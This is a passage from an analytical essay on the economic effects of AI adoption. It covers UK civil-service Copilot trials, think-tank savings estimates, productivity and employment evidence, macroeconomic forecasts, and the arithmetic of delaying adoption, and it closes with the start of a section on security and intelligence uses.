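
The Department for Business and Trade, which took part with 1,000 licences, examined more closely how people used the tool. It asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without, and about a third did. In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the department then adjusted the savings for wasted effort. If someone spent an hour on a task with Copilot and estimated that it saved two hours, but never used the result, the department counted an hour lost. It also counted as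 lost any time spent on tasks that people took on only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
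| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment is a bit harsh, because a new task can be worth doing. But it removes more than two-thirds of the reported saving on data analysis and turns the saving on image generation into a loss, while having much less effect on drafting.

The department also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. They took longer to analyse data in Excel and made more mistakes. They finished slides about eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. With so few people, one good or bad analyst could change the result.

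The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. That finding is only limited evidence against using AI in government, because productivity was not a main aim of the study and the department collected little data on it. Some users said they spent the saved time on policy work, and others used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, published in January 2026, was the first of the three evaluations to include a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences. After adjusting for differences in grade, job and keenness on AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is the best of the three figures, but licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured anyone's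 work before the trial, and the savings were again people's own estimates. The trial also left out Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public.

### The Tony Blair Institute's savings estimates

The Tony Blair Institute made its estimates before any of these results came out. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) calculated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. It then excluded 2.3 million people in short-staffed professions, such as nurses and some teachers, assuming that AI would reduce their unpaid overtime rather than their numbers. This left a saving of a sixth of the public sector's time, worth £41 billion a year in wages, or £37 billion after running costs.

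A fifth of a civil servant's standard day is about 89 minutes, three to five times what Copilot users report. The comparison is a little unfair to TBI, which counted every kind of AI, including robots, and assumed that the state would use it as fully as possible. Copilot was only one product, and the late-2024 version was weaker than today's products. But the trials covered mostly office staff, who ought to gain more than the average public employee. If every public-sector worker saved 19 to 26 minutes a day, the same calculation on the sector's £240 billion wage bill would give savings of roughly £10 billion to £14 billion a year before costs.

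TBI's most-quoted number came two months before the July paper, in the paper that Blair and Warner introduced. That paper projected gains of £40 billion a year after costs, "amounting to £200 billion over a five-year forecast". Multiplying £40 billion by five assumes that every department could use AI fully from the first day. The July paper allowed for the time it takes to install systems and train people, and put the total saving after five years at £15 billion. The first paper counts productivity improvements and the second counts money saved, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a minister planning a five-year budget should use the £15 billion figure.

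Both depend on what AI can do in each job. For the July paper, the Tony Blair Institute combined the Labour Force Survey, a large British household survey, with O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. It then used GPT-4 to judge which tasks AI could do. The institute defended using GPT-4 as a "form of the wisdom of the crowd", because the model had learned from so much human writing.

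The wisdom of crowds works when many people each know a little and make different mistakes, which cancel out. GPT-4's estimates meet neither condition. Few people had timed public servants with and without AI by 2024, so its training data held little direct evidence on the question, and much of the rest was forecasts and marketing. A single model's errors also tend to run in the same direction. If GPT-4 overestimates how well AI handles paperwork, it does so for thousands of tasks, and averaging won't remove the error.

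TBI objected when critics said it had just asked a chatbot. It told PC Gamer, for the article *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024), that it had built its approach on academic papers and empirical research. Dallas Card, who studies language models, first suspected that the critics were being unfair. After reading the method, Card concluded in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that they were not, but credited TBI with describing the method prominently. The institute also compared its estimates for two professions, management analysts and project managers, with a study of similar tasks. This check is useful but limited, because the overall figure covers almost six million employees.

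### From a task to a firm's output

Saving time on a task raises a firm's output only if the saved time goes into something that limits output. Suppose a solicitor spends a fifth of the week drafting contracts and AI halves that, saving a tenth of the week. The firm can take on more work if it has clients waiting, but it may complete no more deals than before if the contracts then sit for three weeks with the other side's lawyers.

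Training staff and reorganising work can also lower measured productivity at first, before the benefits raise it later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It fits the history of computers, and it would support TBI's view that early starters build up an advantage. But during the initial dip, a firm whose productivity will later rise looks the same as one that has wasted its money.

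Some of the best data on what happens inside workplaces comes from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, such as accountants, teachers and programmers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how pay had changed since ChatGPT appeared for chatbot users and similar non-users. The average effect on both pay and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out one larger than 2 per cent. The same was true of daily users.

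The Danish study found that any gains from chatbots had not raised workers' pay or shortened their hours two years on. The economists could not test whether chatbots raised output, because their records of firms' finances ran only to 2022. Most users (85 per cent) put the time they saved into other tasks at work. A few used the tools to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to change the average.

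Employers made a large difference to how much people used AI. About 7 per cent of workers used chatbots daily where employers did nothing, compared with 28 per cent where employers encouraged use, trained people and supplied a company chatbot. In those more supportive workplaces, 19 per cent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. This fits the historical evidence that how intensively a country uses a technology matters more than when it arrives. It also suggests that a government that wants more adoption should consider training.

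*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The team, which includes Nicholas Bloom of Stanford University, ran the survey with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 69 per cent of firms, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not changed their sales per employee over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25 per cent.

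Even the American figure is less than 1 per cent a year, which is useful but far from the transformation Blair describes. The executives may be wrong, because they used AI themselves for only an hour and a half a week on average and answered just as agents were starting to spread. But they know their own sales, so their reports on the past are more reliable than their forecasts.

### Comparing adopters with everyone else

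In the same survey, firms that were already more productive and paid better were more likely to use AI. Simply comparing them with other firms is therefore unreliable, because it would attribute to AI a lead they had before adopting it.

According to the paper that Blair and Warner introduced, businesses using AI tools are 40 per cent more efficient than businesses that don't, and have 70 per cent higher customer and employee satisfaction. But well-run firms please their customers and also try new software early, so these figures don't show that adopting AI would make a badly run firm 40 per cent more efficient.

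Iñaki Aldasoro and co-authors (2026) tried to remove this bias using data on more than 12,000 European firms. They matched each firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' AI adoption rate as a proxy for the European firm's own decision to adopt. A European firm's managers don't influence that rate, so the comparison depends less on who runs the firm. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4 per cent on average, with no fall in employment, and that the gains were larger for firms that also invested in training and software.

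The method does not remove every source of bias, because the kinds of firm that adopt AI early in America may also be the kinds that would have grown quickly in Europe anyway. But a gain of 4 per cent is more believable than one of 40 per cent, and it is the best evidence here that adopters gain as firms and not only on single tasks. The result is hard to reconcile with the 89 per cent of executives who noticed no effect, though the firms and countries differ, and an executive might easily miss a 4 per cent gain while sales were rising and falling for other reasons.

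A single average effect can't show, however, whether adopters pull further ahead each year, as Blair's claim about compounding requires.

### National productivity

Labour productivity has grown well in both Britain and the United States over the past year. British output per hour was 2.5 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Taylor (2026) in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, a post for the Office for National Statistics (ONS). American productivity rose 2.1 per cent over the same period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter alone, which is about 0.9 per cent over the three months.

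British productivity figures are too unreliable to credit AI with recent growth. The ONS has just changed how it measures hours, because its old survey increasingly overstated them. The new method raised its estimate of average productivity growth from 2009 to 2019 from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent a year, a revision unrelated to AI chatbots. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, found that output per worker grew by 2.8 per cent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 using payroll records, but by 0.3 per cent using the survey. They trust the payroll records more, with good reason, but the gap between the two estimates is larger than any plausible effect of AI so far.

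Over a longer period, British productivity growth has not clearly accelerated. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, put output per hour 8.8 per cent above its 2019 level. That is growth of about 1.2 per cent a year, slightly less than in the decade before the pandemic on the same method. The annual rate is also volatile, falling from 4.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6 per cent in the fourth. American growth of 2.1 per cent is close to its average since the Second World War.

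Growth might still have been weaker without AI. A technology that most firms use lightly would add only a few tenths of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from normal variation in the figures. Productivity can also rise for unwelcome reasons. British hours worked fell by 0.5 per cent over the year while output grew by 2 per cent. If low-paid workers lost most of those hours, average productivity would rise even if nobody worked any better. The statistics therefore neither confirm nor contradict the claim that adopters are pulling ahead.

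### Young workers in exposed jobs

People worry more about losing jobs to AI than about productivity, and the most worrying evidence concerns the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the records of ADP, an American payroll company. They estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16 per cent, according to a summary by Yotzov and colleagues.

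A relative decline can be larger than the actual fall in employment. If the number of young workers in less exposed jobs rose from 100 to 110, and the number in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 92, the exposed group would be 16 per cent behind the other although it had shrunk by only 8 per cent. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, so the result isn't simply due to struggling companies cutting staff at every level.

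There are other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A change in American tax rules that year also made software development more expensive. All of this hit programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI. A firm that responded by hiring fewer junior programmers while keeping its senior ones would produce the same pattern without using any AI.

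Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark, where early-career employment has also fallen in occupations exposed to AI. Young people's employment changed by about the same amount whether or not the employer encouraged chatbot use, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest differences. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the workplaces that had adopted them should have cut young people's jobs the most.

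That is good evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys a chatbot and stops hiring graduates, but it leaves some others open. Firms may hold off hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if they don't use it yet. An adopter may take customers from a rival, which then hires fewer people. About 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing, so the two groups of workplaces differ less than they seem to. The Danish data also end in 2024, before agents could take over whole tasks.

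Job losses may appear earlier among freelancers, because clients can drop them without notice. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Teutloff and others that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent after ChatGPT arrived, while demand for programmers who build AI systems rose by 24 per cent. Few of the translators who lost work can have moved into programming AI systems.

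### Who bears the cost

The executives in the same survey expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. They expect output to rise by 0.8 per cent, so almost half of the productivity gain they forecast comes from employing fewer people. The survey could not count jobs that new firms may create. American employees, asked the same question, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

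The way a firm pays its workers determines who benefits when those who stay become more productive. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes a trial at Alibaba in which staff received the same pay per suitable chat whether they or an AI agent handled it, so they could earn more by supervising the agent. A company could later lower that rate. In Denmark, chatbot users' pay had grown no faster than that of similar non-users by the end of 2024.

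The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) is fairly calm about jobs across the economy. In *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, it estimated that full adoption of AI could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, equal to the yearly output of six million workers. But its best guess was that AI's peak effect on unemployment would be "in the low hundreds of thousands" and would then fade, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Blair report on AI's impact on labour markets*. Both estimates can be right only if nearly everyone whose work AI takes over quickly finds other work to do.

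In the public sector, AI saves money largely by allowing the state to employ fewer people. TBI's plan to keep the savings meant about a million fewer workers. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, put the figure at 1.15 million over two parliaments. TBI said the government could instead spend the money on front-line staff, and estimated that 1 per cent of GDP would pay for about a third more NHS workers. That may well be a better use of the money, but it would leave less to reduce the national debt.

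Cutting a million jobs over ten years means losing about 100,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of the public workforce. Far more people than that retire or resign each year, so ministers could probably avoid most redundancies by not replacing some of those who leave. Existing staff would then be fairly safe, and the cuts would mainly hurt young people who would have applied for those jobs. They would get no redundancy pay, and a retraining scheme for displaced workers could easily miss them.

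## Economic models: how much poorer

Most forecasts of what AI will add to a rich country's productivity over ten years range from under 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. They differ largely because they make different guesses about how widely firms will use AI, and a techlash could change how widely they do. On these forecasts, a country that starts a few years late loses a small percentage of its income for a time. It falls steadily further behind only if it keeps using AI less than others, or if early starters gain a lead that latecomers can't close.

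### How economists build a forecast

Many of the forecasts start from Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a task becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the saving on that task times the task's share of the economy. To apply this to AI, economists multiply the share of tasks that AI could affect by the share of those tasks in which firms will adopt it, and then by the average cost saving. The result is the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

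Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known estimate in 2024, for the United States over ten years. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), goes through most of his calculation. Tasks exposed to AI accounted for about 20 per cent of the wage bill. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those tasks, which comes to 4.6 per cent of the economy. He used early trials with call-centre staff and writers to estimate that AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27 per cent. Labour makes up 57 per cent of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 15 per cent.

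0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

That is a gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. On these figures, if a government kept AI out of its economy entirely, the loss would be hard to detect in its growth statistics.

Other economists have changed every one of these inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework but assumed that 60 per cent of tasks are exposed, that half of those are profitable to automate and that the labour saving is 40 per cent. They estimate a gain of 6.8 per cent, almost ten times Acemoglu's. The larger labour saving explains only a factor of about 1.5. Nearly all the rest comes from higher adoption, because they expect AI to change 30 per cent of tasks, while Acemoglu expects 4.6 per cent.

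Acemoglu's 23 per cent figure now looks especially dated because it came from a study of computer vision. Firms often have to pay for a custom-built vision system, whereas anyone can subscribe to a chatbot.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) instead revises the saving from 27 per cent to 175.1 per cent, a projection from experiments in which professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI models of different sizes. Multiplying that by the 19.9 per cent of tasks exposed and the 57 per cent labour share gives a gain of about 20 per cent in ten years. This is too high for two reasons. The calculation has no adoption term, so it assumes that firms use AI for every exposed task. It also uses a productivity increase where the formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who becomes 175 per cent more productive finishes a job in 36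 per cent of the time, a saving of 64 per cent. Using that figure reduces the gain to about 7 per cent, and also applying Acemoglu's adoption rate reduces it to less than 2 per cent.

The estimates also depend on how "exposed" is defined. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025), which updates Acemoglu's inputs from newer studies, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A bookkeeper whose job is 45 per cent automatable therefore adds nothing to the total, though her employer may save a good deal.

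Critics also object to what the formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but left out the most important channels, such as faster research, which could produce goods that nobody makes today.

But the formula could also overstate the gain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and that AI may save less on harder ones. Economists have rarely measured how fast the savings shrink, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026).

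### The OECD's estimates for the G7

Filippucci, Gal and two colleagues at the OECD applied the method to seven large rich countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). They set the average gain on an affected task at 30 per cent and treated it as a saving of capital as well as labour, because someone who finishes early also frees a desk and a computer. Acemoglu's treatment would have reduced that gain to 17 per cent.

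The OECD team also estimated that AI could substantially speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in finance, software and professional services, but only about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. These estimates are for the language models of 2023, with or without extra software built on top, so they are probably too low for the agents of 2026.

The team counted firms as adopters only if they use AI in their core business, so a company where staff sometimes draft an email with a chatbot doesn't qualify. It then considered three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the speed of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. Across these scenarios, 30 to 60 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany would be adopters by 2034, and 15 to 50 per cent in France, Italy and Japan.

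AI then adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. For comparison, computers and communications technology contributed about 1 to 1.5 points a year during the American boom of the 1990s.

Britain does well in these estimates largely because of its mix of industries. The five most exposed sectors make up about 23 per cent of its economy, against about 15 per cent in Italy, Japan or Germany. British ministers can't take much credit for that, and Italy wouldn't get the same mix by removing every restriction on AI. The British estimate is also less certain than it looks, because Filippucci and colleagues had no comparable data on how many British firms use AI now. They inferred the number from the country's skills, digital infrastructure and industries.

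The range from 0.4 to 1.3 points reflects more than resistance to AI, because the slow-adoption scenario also assumes weaker technology. After ten years at those rates, a fast-adopting Britain would be about 9 per cent more productive than a slow-adopting one. But adoption roughly doubles between the two scenarios while the gain more than triples, and the better technology accounts for much of the difference. If doubling adoption simply doubled the gain, the fast adopter would be about 4 per cent ahead after ten years, which is still a lot of money but less than half the 9 per cent gap.

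### Unequal gains between countries

Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF asked how AI would change the gaps between rich and poor countries over ten years. They fed productivity gains into a model of the world economy in which countries trade with, invest in and borrow from one another. Each region's productivity gain depends on its exposure to AI multiplied by its preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

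The United States scores 0.77 for preparedness, and low-income countries score 0.35. In the sector that includes most services sold at home, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Multiplying preparedness by exposure gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries, so AI raises productivity in that sector about a third as much in low-income countries as in the United States.

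The IMF team ran the model with a low and a high assumption about AI's effect, both chosen to fall between Acemoglu's pessimistic estimate and Aghion and Bunel's optimistic one.

| Region | Extra output after ten years, low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
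| Emerging economies in Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Every region ends up richer than today, so "poorer" here means poorer relative to the United States. Britain is among the other advanced economies, whose output rises 0.7 points less than America's over ten years in the high case. That gap is too small to call a "profound" disadvantage, although the model was calibrated before AI agents became common.

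The model does not directly include public hostility to AI. Hostility could reduce a country's preparedness if it led the government to neglect skills or broadband. But the index counts sound regulation in a country's favour, because Cerutti and colleagues believe good rules maintain trust in AI. A government that responded to the techlash with better regulation could therefore raise its score.

Restricted access does more damage. In another simulation, emerging economies other than China, along with low-income countries, get only half the productivity gain because they cannot buy enough advanced chips or other AI technology. Their extra output falls by about 1 percentage point, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Geopolitics and export controls cause the restriction in this simulation, so those countries would fall behind even if they were keen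 to adopt AI.

That would be a setback, because poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. The center warns that AI could slow or reverse this. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, lists some of the barriers poorer countries face, including weak digital infrastructure, low levels of education and scarce finance.

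### Newer forecasts

Official forecasters are cautious. The CBO, the non-partisan budget office of the US Congress, includes wider adoption of generative AI in its outlook. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the boost at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. Fortune (2026) reported that American output would be 1 per cent higher by 2036 than without AI.

Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), sees more potential. It thinks AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to yearly productivity growth within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). It calls the effect highly uncertain and expects most of it in the second half of the decade. Resultsense (2025) reported that the OBR also cut its medium-term forecast for productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent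 a year, despite the possible gains from AI.

The gain for Europe could be around 1 per cent over five years, according to IMF research quoted in *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a briefing for the EU finance ministers who met in Dublin in September.

The broadest forecast of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run, according to the paper's abstract.

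Respondents also considered a future in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, they forecast growth of 3.3 per cent in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). With growth of 3.5 per cent, the economy would be about 25 per cent larger by 2050 than with growth of 2.5 per cent. In the same scenario, the share of adults in the labour force falls from 62.6 to 55 per cent and the richest tenth own 80 per cent of all wealth, which means many people could be worse off in a much richer country.

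Professional forecasters have also become more hopeful. Kishor reports in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that their median forecast for American productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3 per cent in 2023 to 1.8 per cent in early 2026. AI is an obvious reason, but the forecasters don't report how much of the increase they attribute to it.

| Forecast | Horizon | Adoption assumed | Result |
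| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 10 years | 4.6% of tasks | TFP 0.7% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 10 years | 30% of tasks | TFP 6.8% higher |
| Filippucci and colleagues, Britain and US | To 2034 | 30–60% of firms | Labour productivity growth up 0.4–1.3 points a year |
| Cerutti and colleagues, US | 10 years | Depends on exposure and preparedness | Output 1.8–5.4% higher |
| CBO, reported by AEI and Fortune | 2026–2036 | Gradually wider | Productivity growth up 0.1 points a year; output 1% higher |
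| OBR, reported by Bloomberg | Within 10 years | Effects mostly in the second half | Productivity growth up by as much as 0.8 points a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI progress to 2030 | Each respondent's own view | Economy grows 2.5% a year |

Some of these numbers differ because they measure different things. When AI makes capital more profitable, firms invest more, so output rises by more than TFP. In the IMF's high case, world TFP rises by 2.4 per cent in ten years and world output by nearly 4 per cent. The survey's 2.5 per cent is the growth of the whole economy, including growth unrelated to AI. After allowing for these differences, the main disagreement is about how much of the economy will use AI and how much better AI will get.

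Only one of the IMF's exercises deals directly with public resistance. In December 2025 the IMF invited about 50 economists, AI experts and staff to compare two futures over five years. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. AI was equally capable in both futures, but in one, regulation, skill shortages and "societal pushback" slowed its spread, while in the other it spread almost without friction.

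The participants expected stronger growth when AI spread fast. They also expected more sudden job losses, which could leave households unable to repay their debts and so weaken banks. These expectations support both halves of the argument, since resistance would reduce growth but soften the shock to jobs and banks. The participants did not estimate the size of either effect, so the exercise can't be used to decide whether slowing down is worth it.

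### The arithmetic of delay

The cost of a delay is simpler to work out than the gain from AI. The following is illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast.

Suppose AI adds g to annual productivity growth for T years. If a country starts d years late, with d less than T, the leader's advantage grows to (1 + g)^d − 1, then stays there while both countries gain at the same rate. After the leader's T years end, the latecomer still has d years of extra growth left, which close the gap.

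If AI adds 0.5 per cent a year (g) to a country's output, a country that adopts it three years before another ends up 1.5 per cent ahead. If the other country never adopts AI, the lead after T years is (1 + g)^T − 1, which is 10.5 per cent after 20 years. If the other country adopts AI at the same time but gains only half as much from it each year, the lead after 20 years is about 5.1 per cent.

Half a point is close to the amount by which the survey's median growth forecast exceeds the usual medium-run ones. Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's fastest scenario show how much depends on g:

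| Extra growth from AI each year | Leader's advantage over a country three years late | Over one gaining half as much, after 20 years | Over one that never adopts, after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 points | 1.5% | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| 1.3 points (OECD, fast adoption) | 4.0% | 13.7% | 29.5% |

A delay by itself therefore causes only a temporary gap, even when AI is very productive. Blair's "compounding disadvantage" requires something more, such as lasting under-use or a first-mover advantage that keeps growing. Historically, non-Western countries used new technologies about half as intensively as Western ones, which resembles the middle column, but a one-year moratorium is much closer to the column before it.

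A temporary gap can still be expensive, because the country never recovers the income it loses in the meantime. As a rule of thumb, each year of delay costs about one year's worth of the eventual gain. If AI eventually makes a country 10 per cent more productive, a three-year delay costs about 30 per cent of one year's output. For Britain, whose economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, that is around £900 billion, spread over more than 20 years. Ministers who favour a pause should have a good idea of what benefits it would bring.

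When the loss comes depends on how AI spreads. If most of the benefit comes in the early 2030s, as the OBR expects in Britain, a country that waits now may see little difference at first and fall behind later, when its rivals are gaining fastest. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, thinks AI could spread faster and bring benefits sooner than electricity or computers did, according to Eunews (2025). If the same 10 per cent gain took ten years instead of 20, a three-year delay would open a gap of about 3 per cent, though the gap would also close sooner.

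### Whether early starters keep their lead

Skills are the most likely lasting advantage for a country that mainly uses AI, since firms need practice to use it well. But a latecomer can hire people who got that practice elsewhere. And if learning takes two years whenever a country starts, it doesn't widen the gap caused by starting late. Skills can also go out of date. The techniques a firm teaches its staff for one chatbot may be useless with the next. Participants in the IMF exercise worried that retraining would be unreliable because AI may soon shrink the occupations people retrain for as well.

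Data and scale mostly help the companies that build AI. Barhoumi and colleagues describe how the cost of data and computing keeps new firms out, so that a few large ones may take most of the profit. Buying AI early doesn't bring a share of that profit. Britain has valuable data of its own, such as the health service's patient records, but it will still have that data in three years, and more of it.

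Investment is a more serious concern. If AI spreads rapidly, capital will move towards countries with clear rules, reliable power and access to data, and others could lose it. Some of this is already happening. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reported from the IMF's October outlook that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. In the same outlook, 32 countries produced 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April, though war and the price of oil also contributed to the fall. A country that only delays buying AI for its offices avoids owning early equipment that becomes obsolete, but one that loses a chip plant or a cluster of AI firms may not get it back.

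Some obstacles to investment don't come from a techlash. In August 2026, Lagarde warned that Europe could "miss the AI train" if it didn't overcome the fragmentation of its single market (Vasques and Bertuzzi, 2026, *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU*). Removing differences between national rules could help European firms grow even if the public remained as worried about AI as it is now.

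Self-improving AI would be the most powerful first-mover advantage, because a company whose AI did the research that produces better AI could turn a slight lead into a growing one. Economists disagree about how far this could go, because some steps of research are harder to speed up than others. Suppose a drug project spends half its time on analysis and half on laboratory experiments. AI that does the analysis instantly makes the project twice as fast, but even a far cleverer AI can't make it any faster until someone finds a quicker way to run experiments. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such bottlenecks slow growth even when AI can automate research.

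Barhoumi and colleagues likewise accept that automated research could create strong feedback, but don't think an explosion of ever-faster progress is inevitable. If one did come, the country that developed the AI would lead, and how other countries fared would depend heavily on whether the developer chose to sell it.

The best counterargument is that late adopters get cheaper and better tools. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99 per cent. After a fall that large, work that cost an early adopter £100,000 would cost a late adopter less than £1,000. The late adopter also gets a more capable model, and the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* suggest that better models bring larger gains. Late adopters may therefore skip much of the slow start and close part of the gap early.

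This works only if the country eventually adopts AI widely. Officials who spent five years avoiding AI under a temporary rule may keep avoiding it after the rule ends, and suppliers or their governments could restrict access in the meantime. Either could turn a short delay into lasting under-use, whose effects do compound. A government could reduce the first risk by giving the restriction an end date and training staff while it lasts.

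### The cost of accidents

Most of these models leave out the cost of AI accidents. The formula of exposure, adoption and savings has no term for a faulty system that shuts down a bank or wrongly stops thousands of benefit payments. Cerutti and colleagues list several omissions from their own model, including unemployment and the difficulty of reorganising firms, and the model also leaves out accidents. In October, an IMF official named cyberthreats among the risks to the financial system, according to Kurtenbach, but naming a risk in a speech doesn't lower a model's growth estimate.

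If a three-year delay costs 30 per cent of a year's output, it breaks even if it prevents accidents that would have cost at least that much. It could make a disaster that destroys a whole year's output 30 percentage points less likely, or prevent smaller failures worth 1.5 per cent of output every year for 20 years. Either is a lot to expect from slower adoption in offices and hospitals. Under Acemoglu's much smaller estimate of the gain from AI, the same delay costs about 4 per cent of a year's output, so preventing far less harm would justify it. But AI capable enough to deliver the larger gain could probably do more damage too, so the cost of waiting and the harm that waiting might prevent are likely to rise together.

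## Security, AI incidents and the case for slowing down

The claim that slow adopters become less secure is partly right. Intelligence agencies and network defenders have good reasons to adopt AI quickly. It is much harder to see how adoption by councils and law firms makes a country safer, and each new AI system gives attackers another way in. Most of the alarm in September 2026 was about the dangers of building more capable models, and a country can't escape those dangers by using less AI at home.

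### AI in intelligence work

Blair wanted AI to be central to intelligence operations, according to Harding. The practical case is that an intelligence agency collects far more messages, images and bank records than its analysts can read, and AI can translate them and pick out the ones worth an analyst's time. Britain would be worse off if Russian analysts could search a stolen archive in an afternoon while British analysts needed three months.

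In 2020 Alexander Babuta, Marion Oswald and Ardi Janjeva at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, studied uses of AI in national security on behalf of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They saw good uses in office administration, cyber defence and analysing large collections of data, but expected little from software that predicts what an individual will do.

Arithmetic supports them. Suppose 100 people in a population of ten million are planning an attack, and a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. AI has improved greatly since 2020, but plotters are still rare, so even a very good system would flag far more innocent people than plotters.

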